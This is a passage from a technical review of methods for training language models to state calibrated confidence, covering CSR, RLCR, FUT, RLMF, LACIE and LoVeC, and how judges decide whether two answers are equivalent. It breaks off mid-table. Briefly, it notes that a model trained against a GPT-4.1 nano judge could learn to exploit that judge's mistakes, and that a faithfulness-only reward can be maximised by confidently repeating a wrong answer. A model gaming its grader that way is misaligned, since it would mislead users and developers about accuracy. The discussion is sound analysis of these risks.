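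RLCR had a further disadvantage in the main comparison because Yu and colleagues kept its original training settings, so it was trained with paragraphs in the prompt but tested without them. The experiment that supplied paragraphs during testing partly corrects for this mismatch. On HotpotQA, supplying them lowered the ECE of the RLCR-trained Qwen from 0.237 to 0.124. But its AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.665, so the missing paragraphs do not explain its weak discrimination.

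Even with the paragraphs, an ECE of 0.124 is far above the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reported. Their test questions often lacked relevant paragraphs, and they started from a pretrained model and used twice as many training questions. An early version of the CSR paper describes training all methods with less compute, using fewer rollouts per question and small added adapters instead of updating the whole model.

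The number of rollouts could matter because a smaller group is likely to contain fewer different confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in this kind of training, the model learns only from values that occur in the rollouts. The CSR results therefore show how RLCR performs under a limited training budget, which may not be the best it can do.

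GPT-4.1 nano marked answers in both training and testing, so a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the test would then count those mistakes as successes. CSR's gains mostly remained when word overlap replaced the judge in comparing rollouts, and they also appeared in the three SIMBA UQ scores. These two checks make it less likely that the gains depend on how the judge assesses agreement, but neither replaced the judge in deciding which answers were right. That is less of a problem for the comparison with the correctness reward, which used the same judge in training.

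The experiments also do not compare CSR with a base model without instruction tuning, the kind that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated. Sampling such a model 16 times would show how much of CSR's improvement only restores calibration that instruction tuning had damaged.

Yu and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating every training run would take a lot of compute. A CSR run took 9 to 32 hours on one GPU, depending on the model, and an RLCR run took 18 to 37. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives an AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.015. CSR's closed-book lead over the correctness reward on HotpotQA was between 0.05 and 0.10 for all five models, which is too large and too consistent to be due to the choice of questions. The lead of 0.014 on HotpotQA with passages could easily be due to that choice. The variation between training runs is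 unknown, but the code is public, so other groups can measure it.

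## Can a model be rewarded for stating the confidence its own samples show?

CSR makes agreement between samples more informative, but a user has to ask the same question several times to see it. One response would be enough if the model wrote this information next to its answer. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt train a model to write its confidence, but they score that confidence against whether the answer is right. Two newer methods score it against how consistently the model gives that answer.

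### Faithful and factual calibration

Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times and gives the same wrong answer 19 times, each time with a stated confidence of 95%. That figure accurately describes how often the model gives the answer, but as a probability of being right it is almost as bad as possible, with a Brier penalty of 0.90. A stated confidence of 5% would have reduced the penalty to 0.0025, but the user would not have learned that the model nearly always gives this answer.

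Faithful calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its sampled answers, while factual calibration is how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. A model that behaves as in the example on many questions has good faithful calibration but poor factual calibration.

Let s be the stated confidence in an answer, g the share of samples that support it, and p the probability that it is right. Then

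|s − p| ≤ |s − g| + |g − p|.

Training for faithfulness reduces |s − g|, the gap between stated confidence and sample consistency, but not |g − p|, which depends on how well consistency tracks the truth. If |g − p| is already small, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models, a faithful statement is also factually calibrated. Instruction-tuned models are often too consistent in their mistakes, in which case a faithful statement is overconfident too.

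Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, accept that their models can still be confidently wrong. They think models should learn to get facts right in earlier training, and that hedging should only report the uncertainty a model already has. Training for faithfulness has the practical advantage of needing no reference answers.

### Teaching hedges by example

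Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), uses supervised training instead of a reward:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Add the hedge that fits this share. The scale runs from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

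The test in step 2 is more lenient than requiring answers to mean the same thing. "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other, so each counts as support for the other, whereas the clustering for semantic entropy put them in separate clusters.

Hedging doesn't change the answers, so they appear in the training data in the same proportions as in the model's original samples. After training, OLMo2-13B still gave nearly the same mix of answers, though its accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

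To measure faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 convert each hedge into a number and computed 1 − |s − g| for each answer. They sorted the answers into ten bins by consistency and averaged over the bins, so that rare levels of consistency counted as much as common ones. Without FUT, three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked for hedges. With FUT, they scored 0.71, 0.78 and 0.79 when an auxiliary model had worked the hedges into the training sentences. Scores were lower when a template had added the hedges at the end.

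These scores look better than they are. A model that always said "50%" would be off by 0.25 on average over the ten bins, so it would score 0.75 without conveying anything. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges are unrelated to its consistency, which is true of a model that always sounds certain but not of one that always says "50%".

The FUT models vary their hedges. On PopQA, OLMo2-13B attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half of its answers. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied in one sample, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The hedge correctly indicates that few other samples named Michell, but a reader would take the sentence as a denial rather than a guess.

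### A reward for faithful numbers

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues from Yale and Google (2026) used faithfulness as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They call the method RLMF. "Metacognitive" refers to a model's ability to judge its own performance.

The model writes its answer in sentences and puts a confidence between 0.00 and 1.00 after each one. GRPO samples 32 such responses per question, and the trainer also uses them to estimate consistency. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares each sentence with the other sampled responses. Each of those responses counts as 1 if the sentence is consistent with it, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the judge can't apply the test. The average of these values is the sentence's consistency g.

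For a response with N sentences and stated confidences c, the faithfulness reward is

r = (1/N) Σ [1 − (c − g)²].

This reward has the form of a Brier score, with consistency in place of correctness. A model could earn the maximum by giving the same wrong answer every time with 100% confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore add a correctness reward and a factual-calibration reward, 1 − (average stated confidence − correctness)². Two further rewards enforce the format. The weights are 12 for faithfulness, 1 each for correctness and factual calibration, and 3 for each format reward.

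The weights determine what number the model should write. For a one-sentence answer with consistency g and probability p of being right, the two calibration terms cost 12(c − g)² + (c − p)² on average, apart from a constant. The cost is lowest at

c = (12g + p)/13.

For the wrong answer that appears in 19 of 20 samples, g is 0.95 and p is 0, so the best stated confidence is 0.88. The factual term lowers the confidence by only seven percentage points, which would still leave a user badly misled.

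### The self-judgment factor

RLMF also asks the model how faithful its own response was. In a separate prompt, the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidences match its internal confidence. The trainer compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of their consistency:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Take a response with four sentences.

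| Sentence | Stated confidence | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Three of the four gaps are within 0.10, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75.

The trainer multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z only for responses that are more faithful than the group's average. The faithfulness reward here is 0.9825, or 11.79 after weighting. If the group's mean is 11.49, the response is 0.30 above it, and the multiplier raises this to 0.60 with the accurate self-judgment or 0.525 with the inaccurate one. A response below the mean gets no benefit from an accurate self-judgment, so a model can't gain by writing unfaithful numbers and correctly predicting that they are unfaithful.

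### From numbers to hedges

Numbers after every sentence make awkward prose, so a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rewrites the response. For each sentence, it receives 20 hedges that suit the stated confidence, drawn from surveys in which people rated how confident various phrases sound. It also receives a description of the audience and style, so developers can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning. One rewritten answer begins, "My best guess is that Compliance was produced by Magnolia Pictures".

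### How well RLMF worked

Liu and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 PopQA questions each and tested them on ten datasets, with 1,000 questions per dataset. Besides PopQA, the tests included SimpleQA, science exams, competition mathematics, unanswerable questions and hallucination detection. The baselines were FUT, the MetaFaith prompting method, and reinforcement learning with the same rewards but without Z.

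They also revised the faithfulness measure, because the older one penalizes a model whose consistency never falls in some of the bins. The new version covers only the range of consistency values that occurs. The table shows averages over the ten datasets.

| Model | Untrained | MetaFaith | FUT | Plain RL | RLMF | RLMF, rewritten as hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
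| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

RLMF scored highest for every model, and rewriting barely changed its scores. Three larger commercial models, prompted to hedge but not trained for it, scored between 0.61 (GPT-5) and 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B alone, where standard reinforcement learning did worse than no training. The gain is about 9% for the other three models. Liu and colleagues noticed that standard training often left models writing gibberish after an unclosed tag, which may explain the Qwen3-8B result.

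A constant "50%" would again score about 0.75 if consistency covered the whole range, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it seems. The results at separate levels of consistency are more convincing. For Llama trained with plain RL, Liu and colleagues report a PopQA score of 0.71 where consistency was below 0.1 and 0.90 where it was above 0.9, while a constant "50%" would score about 0.55 in both cases. The trained model was therefore adjusting its stated confidence to its consistency. With RLMF, the two matched about equally well at all levels.

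Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and changed by no more than two points for the Qwen models. Factual calibration is harder to assess because the paper's Brier score compares correctness with consistency, not with the confidence the model stated. All four models improved on this score, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.31 to 0.19 and Llama from 0.33 to 0.26. The paper does not report AUROC, so its results can't be compared directly with those of CSR.

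The claim that training on one dataset carries over to nine others needs qualifying, because before reinforcement learning each model went through supervised training on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks. These examples taught the output format, but they also taught the model to state faithful confidences on every test task, since the confidence in each example was the model's own measured consistency. Without this supervised training, the average for Qwen3-8B was 0.69 instead of 0.83, while Llama's was only a few hundredths lower.

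### Does the self-judgment help?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the rise in Z during training that RLMF makes models better at judging themselves. A simpler explanation is that only the responses improved, since the trainer updates the model on its responses and not on its self-ratings. If a model always rated itself highly, Z would rise as its statements became more faithful, even if its judgment never improved.

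When Z is close to 1, the factor roughly doubles the reward for above-average faithfulness and leaves the penalty for below-average faithfulness unchanged. A fixed multiplier of 2 on the above-average rewards would do the same without any self-judgment. The reported ablations don't include such a multiplier, so they can't separate the benefit of self-judgment from the benefit of the extra weight.

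The method was sensitive to the formula for Z. Llama's average was 0.84 with the squared difference, 0.77 with the absolute difference, 0.62 with the difference raised to the power 3/4, and 0.74 with its square root. There is no obvious reason for the power 3/4 to do worse than both the absolute difference and the square root, so some of this spread is probably variation between training runs. That makes the 0.07 gain over plain RL on the same model less certain, although similar gains on two other models support it.

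Other ablations support the choice of rewards. In early runs on PopQA, removing the correctness reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 39% to 27%, and reducing the faithfulness weight from 12 to 5 lowered the faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.50. When Liu and colleagues used Z as a separate reward instead of a multiplier, faithfulness was nearly the same (0.79 against 0.80), but accuracy fell from 41% to 31%.

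The choice of training questions mattered about as much as Z. Before training, each model rated how well the hedging in its own answers matched its confidence, and Liu and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions. Training on these questions gave averages of 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for random questions. Training only on low-rated questions made Llama underconfident on questions it answered consistently, while training only on high-rated ones made it overconfident on questions it answered inconsistently.

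Three graduate students compared the rewritten answers with FUT's on 120 examples and preferred the rewritten ones about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. This comparison tested the wording, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten answers helped readers decide better which answers to trust.

### What a listener concludes

Two methods from 2024 did aim at the reader's decisions. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model on the reactions of a simulated listener. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, removed the answer from each response, and had a second language model act as the listener and accept or reject the response. With the answer hidden, the listener had to rely on tone, hedges and supporting detail.

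They then compared the listener's decision with whether the hidden answer matched the reference. The best outcomes were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it rejected. A rejected right answer ranked lower, and an accepted wrong answer ranked last. They used DPO to train the model toward responses with better outcomes.

Across three models, the listener's AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points on a 100-point scale, and its calibration error fell by 7.8 points. In a test with 100 trivia questions, human annotators also accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The trained model also said "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong, though nobody had explicitly trained it to abstain.

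LACIE compares how confident an answer makes a listener with whether the answer is correct. It does not measure whether the model's own samples agree. The listener's confidence can reflect cues that a number leaves out, such as an invented anecdote that makes a wrong answer sound well informed.

Linguistic calibration, which Band and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to long answers. Its reward scores the probabilities a reader would assign after reading the text, so a hedge is rewarded if it helps the reader forecast accurately. As Eikema and colleagues describe it, the training examples come from summaries of several sampled answers, with hedges that reflect how much the samples agree. Reinforcement learning then aligns those hedges with correctness.

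SaySelf (Xu et al., 2024) also used disagreement between samples, with a language model summarizing where several chains of reasoning differed. The trained model learned to write such summaries and state a confidence alongside them. Its reward, too, compared confidence with correctness. Both methods therefore used the samples to word the model's doubt but relied on reference answers to set its confidence level.

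### A confidence for every sentence

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of little use. In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, as in RLMF, but the trainer compares it with a fact-check. A language model reads the sentence and evidence from Wikipedia or a web search, then gives the sentence a factuality score f between 0 and 1. The trainer rescales the confidence to the same range, giving c, and scores each sentence with Rewarding Doubt's logarithmic rule, using f in place of a right-or-wrong outcome. The reward is the average over the sentences. A sentence with f = 0.5 earns the most at c = 0.5.

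They compare against LUQ, which samples several long responses and measures how much they support each other. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with GRPO on WildHallucinations, a set of topics taken from people's conversations with chatbots.

| Dataset | LUQ, ECE | LoVeC, ECE | LUQ, rank correlation | LoVeC, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
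| Biographies | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| PopQA, long answers | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the factuality scores. It is a fairer comparison than ECE, because LUQ involves no training and a simple rescaling of its scores might remove much of its ECE. LoVeC's lead by this measure is small, but it processed the 792 test questions about 20 times faster.

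ECE is again misleading by itself. The untrained Llama had an ECE of 0.06 on WildHallucinations, lower than LoVeC's, but its rank correlation was only 0.09.

### Several answers in one response

A confidence score for a single answer doesn't show what the alternatives are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model writes three distinct answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences, so the model earns the most reward when each confidence matches the chance that its answer is correct. Together, the answers and confidences give something like the distribution that repeated sampling would reveal, but training never compares them with actual samples.

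On DDXPlus, a set of simulated patients with several plausible diagnoses, this approach calibrated the top answer about as well as ordinary RLCR did (ECE of 0.01 versus 0.02). It gave three diagnoses in 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate RLCR responses. However, its top answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, calibration got worse, with an ECE of 0.31 for the top answer against 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to one, as if the right answer had to be on the list. The list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. The reward penalizes this, but training did not fix it, presumably because the rollouts seldom included a lower total.

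The method also depends on what counts as a distinct answer. For programming tasks, Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example of diverse output, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. These two differ only in which intermediate results they store, so the three programs represent only two semantically distinct solutions.

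### One statement or many samples

Stating confidence takes less compute per answer than measuring agreement between samples, because most of that measurement happens during training. Preparing the examples for FUT took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on one GPU, after which each answer needs a single generation. RLMF needs one more call to rewrite the answer with hedges. The user gets a readable statement of confidence attached to the sentence it concerns.

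"A single generation" can still be long, as it was with RLCR. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) advises giving a model enough computation when it answers before trusting its self-reported confidence.

Anyone who can sample a model can measure how much its answers agree, without requiring a special output format, even if the developer never trained the model to report confidence. A stated confidence depends on training that may not carry over to a new task, and it can vary between responses that give the same answer.

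If a model's stated confidence perfectly matches the agreement between its samples, it can rank answers no better than agreement does, and it will also be high when every sample makes the same mistake. Confidence trained against correctness can draw on other signs of error. The LoVeC experiments suggest that it does, because combining LoVeC's scores with LUQ's, which measure agreement between samples, raised the rank correlation by about five points on average. If LoVeC's scores had only reproduced that agreement, combining them would have helped little.

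## How is it decided that two answers mean the same?

Every measure of agreement between samples depends on an equivalence judge. A model that alternates between "Taoiseach" and "Prime Minister of Ireland" looks unsure if the judge treats these as different answers, although both name the same office. In CSR, the judge also compares each rollout with the reference, so its mistakes change which answers count as right.

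Yu and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA: what position did Charles Haughey hold when he dissolved the lower house of the Irish parliament in 1989? The reference answer is "Taoiseach of Ireland", the Irish title of the prime minister. The table compares four possible answers with this reference using five methods, listed roughly in order of the computation they need. The exact-match and F1 results follow from their definitions. The other three columns are illustrative, not the output of particular models. F1 accepts an answer at 0.5 or above, and embedding similarity at 0.8 or above.

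| Answer | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Embedding similarity (illustrative) | Two-way entailment (illustrative) | Language model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taoiseach | no | 0.50, yes | 0.94, yes | yes | yes |
| Prime Minister of Ireland | no | 0.57, yes | 0.88, yes | yes | yes |
| Prime Minister | no | 0, no | 0.71, no | no | yes |
| President of Ireland (wrong) | no | 0.67, yes | 0.85, yes | no | no |

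### Matching words

Exact match lowercases both texts, removes punctuation and articles, and checks whether the results are identical. It needs almost no computation and rarely accepts a wrong answer. In the example, it rejects all four answers, three of which are right.

Word-overlap F1, which Rewarding Doubt also uses, equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "Taoiseach" shares one word with the three-word reference, so it scores 2/4. "President of Ireland" shares "of" and "Ireland" and scores 4/6, the highest of the four, although it is the only wrong answer. Any threshold low enough to accept a right answer therefore accepts the wrong one too. F1 is also zero when two answers express the same meaning with no words in common. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland",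 which mean the same thing in context.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. The judge computes the cosine of the angle between two answers' vectors and counts the answers as having the same meaning if the cosine is above a threshold. For 16 answers, the embedding model runs 16 times, and comparing all 120 pairs then takes only simple arithmetic.

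The drawback of relying on similarity is that similar texts can have different meanings, like the titles of Ireland's president and prime minister. In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on medical terms. They built pairs of synonyms, replaced a known share of them with different concepts, and checked how closely each method recovered the true level of agreement. They conclude that embeddings scale well but have trouble telling similar concepts apart.

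*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) addresses this by retraining the embedding model so that two right answers to the same question get similar vectors, while a right and a wrong answer get different ones. The training never uses matching wrong answers as positive examples, so the model might learn to group only right answers. The paper argues that the model learns equivalence in general and also groups different wordings of the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy needs this because a repeated mistake shows up as misplaced confidence only if its different wordings form one cluster.

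Embedding similarity can also serve directly as a reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used it to train Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. If s is the cosine similarity to the reference and τ a threshold, the reward is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is above τ,

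0 otherwise.

With τ = 0.6, for example, a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.5. Zhang and colleagues set τ to the level the model had reached after brief supervised training, so only improvement beyond that level earns a reward. A second reward for staying in one language keeps the model from earning a high similarity score by mixing languages, which the multilingual embedding would otherwise allow. After training on translation, the model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than one trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which had lost more of its earlier ability.

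A graded reward suits translation, where many wordings are acceptable and some are better than others, but it suits factual questions less well. For example, with τ = 0.6, "President of Ireland" would receive a reward of 0.63 for its illustrative similarity of 0.85.

### Entailment and language models

Two-way entailment uses a model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other. "Taoiseach of Ireland" implies "Prime Minister", but "Prime Minister" alone does not imply Ireland, so the two don't count as the same unless the model is also given the question. Testing both directions for 120 pairs takes 240 runs of the model.

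Wullschleger and colleagues combine the two probabilities into one score using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. With 0.95 in one direction and 0.30 in the other, the score is 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 would accept this pair even though one direction clearly fails. Requiring each direction to pass separately avoids this problem.

A large language model costs more to run but can use the question and its general knowledge. Yu and colleagues show GPT-4.1 nano the question and two responses, and ask for "yes" or "no". The prompt tells the judge not to use its own knowledge, presumably so that it compares the answers without judging which is true. But matching "Taoiseach" with "Prime Minister of Ireland" requires knowing what a Taoiseach is. The judge did match them in the 16 answers from the correctness-trained Llama, where the first answer was "Taoiseach", a later one was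 "The Prime Minister of Ireland", and all 16 ended up in one cluster.

The judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) runs the judge twice, with the answers in different orders, and averages the two scores. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a judge gives the same verdict in both orders before using it. In CSR, the judge sees each pair of rollouts once, and the trainer assumes the reverse order would give the same verdict.

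Direct matching and language model judgments can also be used together. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images, gives credit for direct matches immediately and sends only the remaining answers to a language model. This reduces the number of model calls without losing correct answers that use different words.

### Hard cases

Whether two answers match can depend on the question. The grouping prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists "Paris" and "The capital of France" as equivalent. That is correct if the question asks where the Louvre is, but if it asks for the capital of France, the second answer only repeats the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines matching as equivalence in the context of the question.

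It is harder to decide how much detail two answers must share to count as the same, as in the semantic entropy example of "1998" and "1 October 1998". *Calibrated?* (2026) groups answers to medical questions with a prompt that puts two answers together if they recommend the same drug or drug class, and separates them if they recommend different drugs. Lisinopril and enalapril are different drugs of the same class, so the first rule groups them and the second separates them. The paper acknowledges that several valid groupings can exist.

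Partly right answers cause many disagreements between language-model judges and human annotators. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) describes a question about the profession two people shared. The reference was "actor", and a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". In another case, the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the model answered only "hip hop artist". The judge accepted both answers and the annotator rejected both.

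Some judges give partial credit. The rubric in *Setoka* (2026) scores an answer 0.3 to 0.6 if it is partly correct but lacks important details. If a trainer replaces the right-or-wrong outcome in a Brier score with such a grade, the best stated confidence is the expected grade. A confidence of 0.5 could then describe an answer that is certainly half right or one that has an even chance of being completely right.

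Whether the judge groups similar wrong names together can change a confidence score a great deal. For the memorial park in Omaha, the correctness-trained Llama answered Fontenberry seven times, Fontenello six times, Fontenot twice and Lake Manawa once, sometimes with "Park" and sometimes with "Memorial Park". The reported confidence of 0.313 is exactly the score for four clusters, one per name, so the judge ignored the word "Memorial" and kept the similar names apart. If it had treated the three names beginning with "Fonten" as misspellings of one park, the confidence would have been 0.79.

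F1 groups these answers differently. "Fontenberry Park" and "Fontenello Park" share one of their two words, so they score 0.5, which passes the threshold Yu and colleagues chose for Llama. "Fontenberry Park" and "Fontenello Memorial Park" score only 0.4. Applying this rule to the answers in order produces one cluster of ten answers and another of six, and a confidence of 0.52. The clusters mainly reflect whether an answer includes "Memorial".

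### Verdicts that are not transitive

Clusters make sense only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Pairwise judgments can break this rule. For example, a judge might match "an ACE inhibitor" with both "lisinopril" and "enalapril", which are drugs in that class, but treat the two drugs as different.

The greedy rule used for semantic entropy settles such conflicts by comparing each answer only with the first answer in each cluster, so the result depends on the order of the answers. If "lisinopril" comes first, it forms a cluster with "an ACE inhibitor", "enalapril" starts a second one, and the confidence is 0.53. If "an ACE inhibitor" comes first, both drugs join it and the confidence is 1. CSR's training reward does not use clusters, but a user who computes semantic entropy from the trained model's answers still faces this problem.

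*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) processes answers from most to least probable, so that the most probable answer in each cluster represents it. This order is less arbitrary, but the method still assumes transitivity within a cluster. The paper also measures how often a cluster contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not. A high rate shows that the judge is merging different meanings.

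Nakkiran and colleagues have a language model reduce each response to a short standard answer, then group responses whose standard answers are the same. Each response belongs to exactly one group, and 16 responses need only 16 model calls because no pairs are compared. However, the model may reduce one response to "Taoiseach" and another with the same meaning to "Prime Minister", since it processes each response separately.

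*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two clustering errors. Splitting one meaning into several clusters makes confidence too low, and merging different meanings makes it too high. In audits the paper cites, language models clustered short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Their most common mistake was splitting long-winded refusals into separate clusters.

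### Replacing CSR's judge with word overlap

In CSR, 28 of the 36 judge calls per training question compare rollouts with each other. Yu and colleagues tried using F1 for these comparisons instead, both in training and when clustering the test answers. GPT-4.1 nano still decided which answers were right. For each model, they chose the F1 threshold that agreed best with the judge on training rollouts. The table shows averages over the four closed-book datasets.

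| Model | F1 threshold | CSR ECE, judge | CSR ECE, F1 | CSR AUROC, judge | CSR AUROC, F1 | Untrained AUROC, judge | Untrained AUROC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.834 | 0.812 | 0.747 | 0.692 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.749 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.805 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.645 |

Average ECE changed by less than 0.01 for every model, but AUROC fell by 0.023 for Llama, 0.052 for Qwen and 0.062 for Mistral. On HotpotQA, where most answers are short names, AUROC fell by at most 0.019. It fell most on MSMARCO, where answers are free-form sentences, dropping from 0.800 to 0.651 for Qwen and from 0.735 to 0.604 for Mistral. Two paraphrases of the same sentence may share few words, so F1 probably puts them in separate clusters.

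The stable ECE does not show that F1 identifies equivalent answers well, because a strict F1 threshold can improve calibration by separating them. Putting equivalent answers in different clusters lowers confidence, which reduces ECE when the model is overconfident. For the untrained Qwen, switching the clustering from the judge to F1 lowered ECE from 0.259 to 0.197 on the same answers.

Much of the drop in AUROC may come from clustering the test answers by F1, so the drop doesn't show that F1 makes training worse. When only the clustering changed, the untrained models' AUROC fell by 0.039 to 0.099, about as much as the CSR models' did. A developer could train with F1 to save language model calls and use a language model to cluster the answers later. Testing that combination would separate F1's effect on training from its effect on clustering the test answers.

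### How often judges agree with people

Ho and colleagues collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers to questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA. Exact match correlated with these verdicts at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40. The best of six F1 thresholds reached only 0.45. Among the language models used as judges, Mistral-7B reached 0.65 and Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.85.

The models in that study often answered in full sentences, which exact match rejects even when they contain the reference. CSR prompts for short answers, so the gap is probably smaller there. Qwen's correlation with human judgments also varied with the type of answer. It was 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names and 0.77 for places, but 0.35 for job titles. The job title result comes from only 72 answers, many of which were partly right.

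Only one person assessed each of those answers, so the study doesn't show how much people agree. Chandak and colleagues had two people grade answers to difficult questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent language models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. But Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders considered specific and that had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the original questions, and therefore most of the cases where equivalence is hardest to define.

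Chandak and colleagues also found that judging is much more accurate with a reference answer. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 with the true verdicts when it compared answers with a reference, and 0.72 when it judged their correctness without one. CSR's judge only compares two given answers, which is the easier of these tasks.

Other checks on short answers give similar results:

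- *ListQA* (2026), a test of answers in list form, reports that a language model agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.79. The two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.
- *SciEGQA* (2025), which covers questions about scientific papers, reports 92.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 on 200 answers, using a majority vote of several judges.
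- For *EnronQA* (2025), a set of questions about emails, one of the authors checked 200 verdicts by hand and disagreed with four.

The choice of judge still matters. *MInfoVisQA* compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B as judges of the same answers. All three ranked four tested models in the same order, but the experiment had no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge is most accurate. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 235-billion-parameter judge differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings.

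Grouping several answers is harder than comparing two, because errors add up. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), experts and a language model each scored how far 100 sets of five responses agreed in meaning. The model's score matched the experts' for 66% of the sets and was within one point for 91%. If each pair of responses were judged independently with 96% accuracy, all ten pairs in a group of five would be judged correctly about 66% of the time, and all 28 pairs in a group of eight only 32% of the time. But a single mistake changes an agreement rate by only 1/7 in a group of eight, so most of these groups would still give a useful reward.

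The CSR paper does not report how often GPT-4.1 nano agrees with people. Ahmed and colleagues found that semantic entropy was consistent across several judge models in their own experiments, but judges that agree with each other can make the same mistakes.

### What judge errors do to stated confidence

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The judge rejects right answers at rate b and accepts wrong answers at rate a. The probability that it accepts this answer is

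q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A model trained with a proper scoring rule, such as the one in RLCR or Rewarding Doubt, therefore learns to state q instead of p. The table shows the result for a strict exact-match rule and a fairly good language-model judge, using assumed error rates.

| True probability p | Exact match (b = 0.3, a = 0) | Language model (b = 0.1, a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
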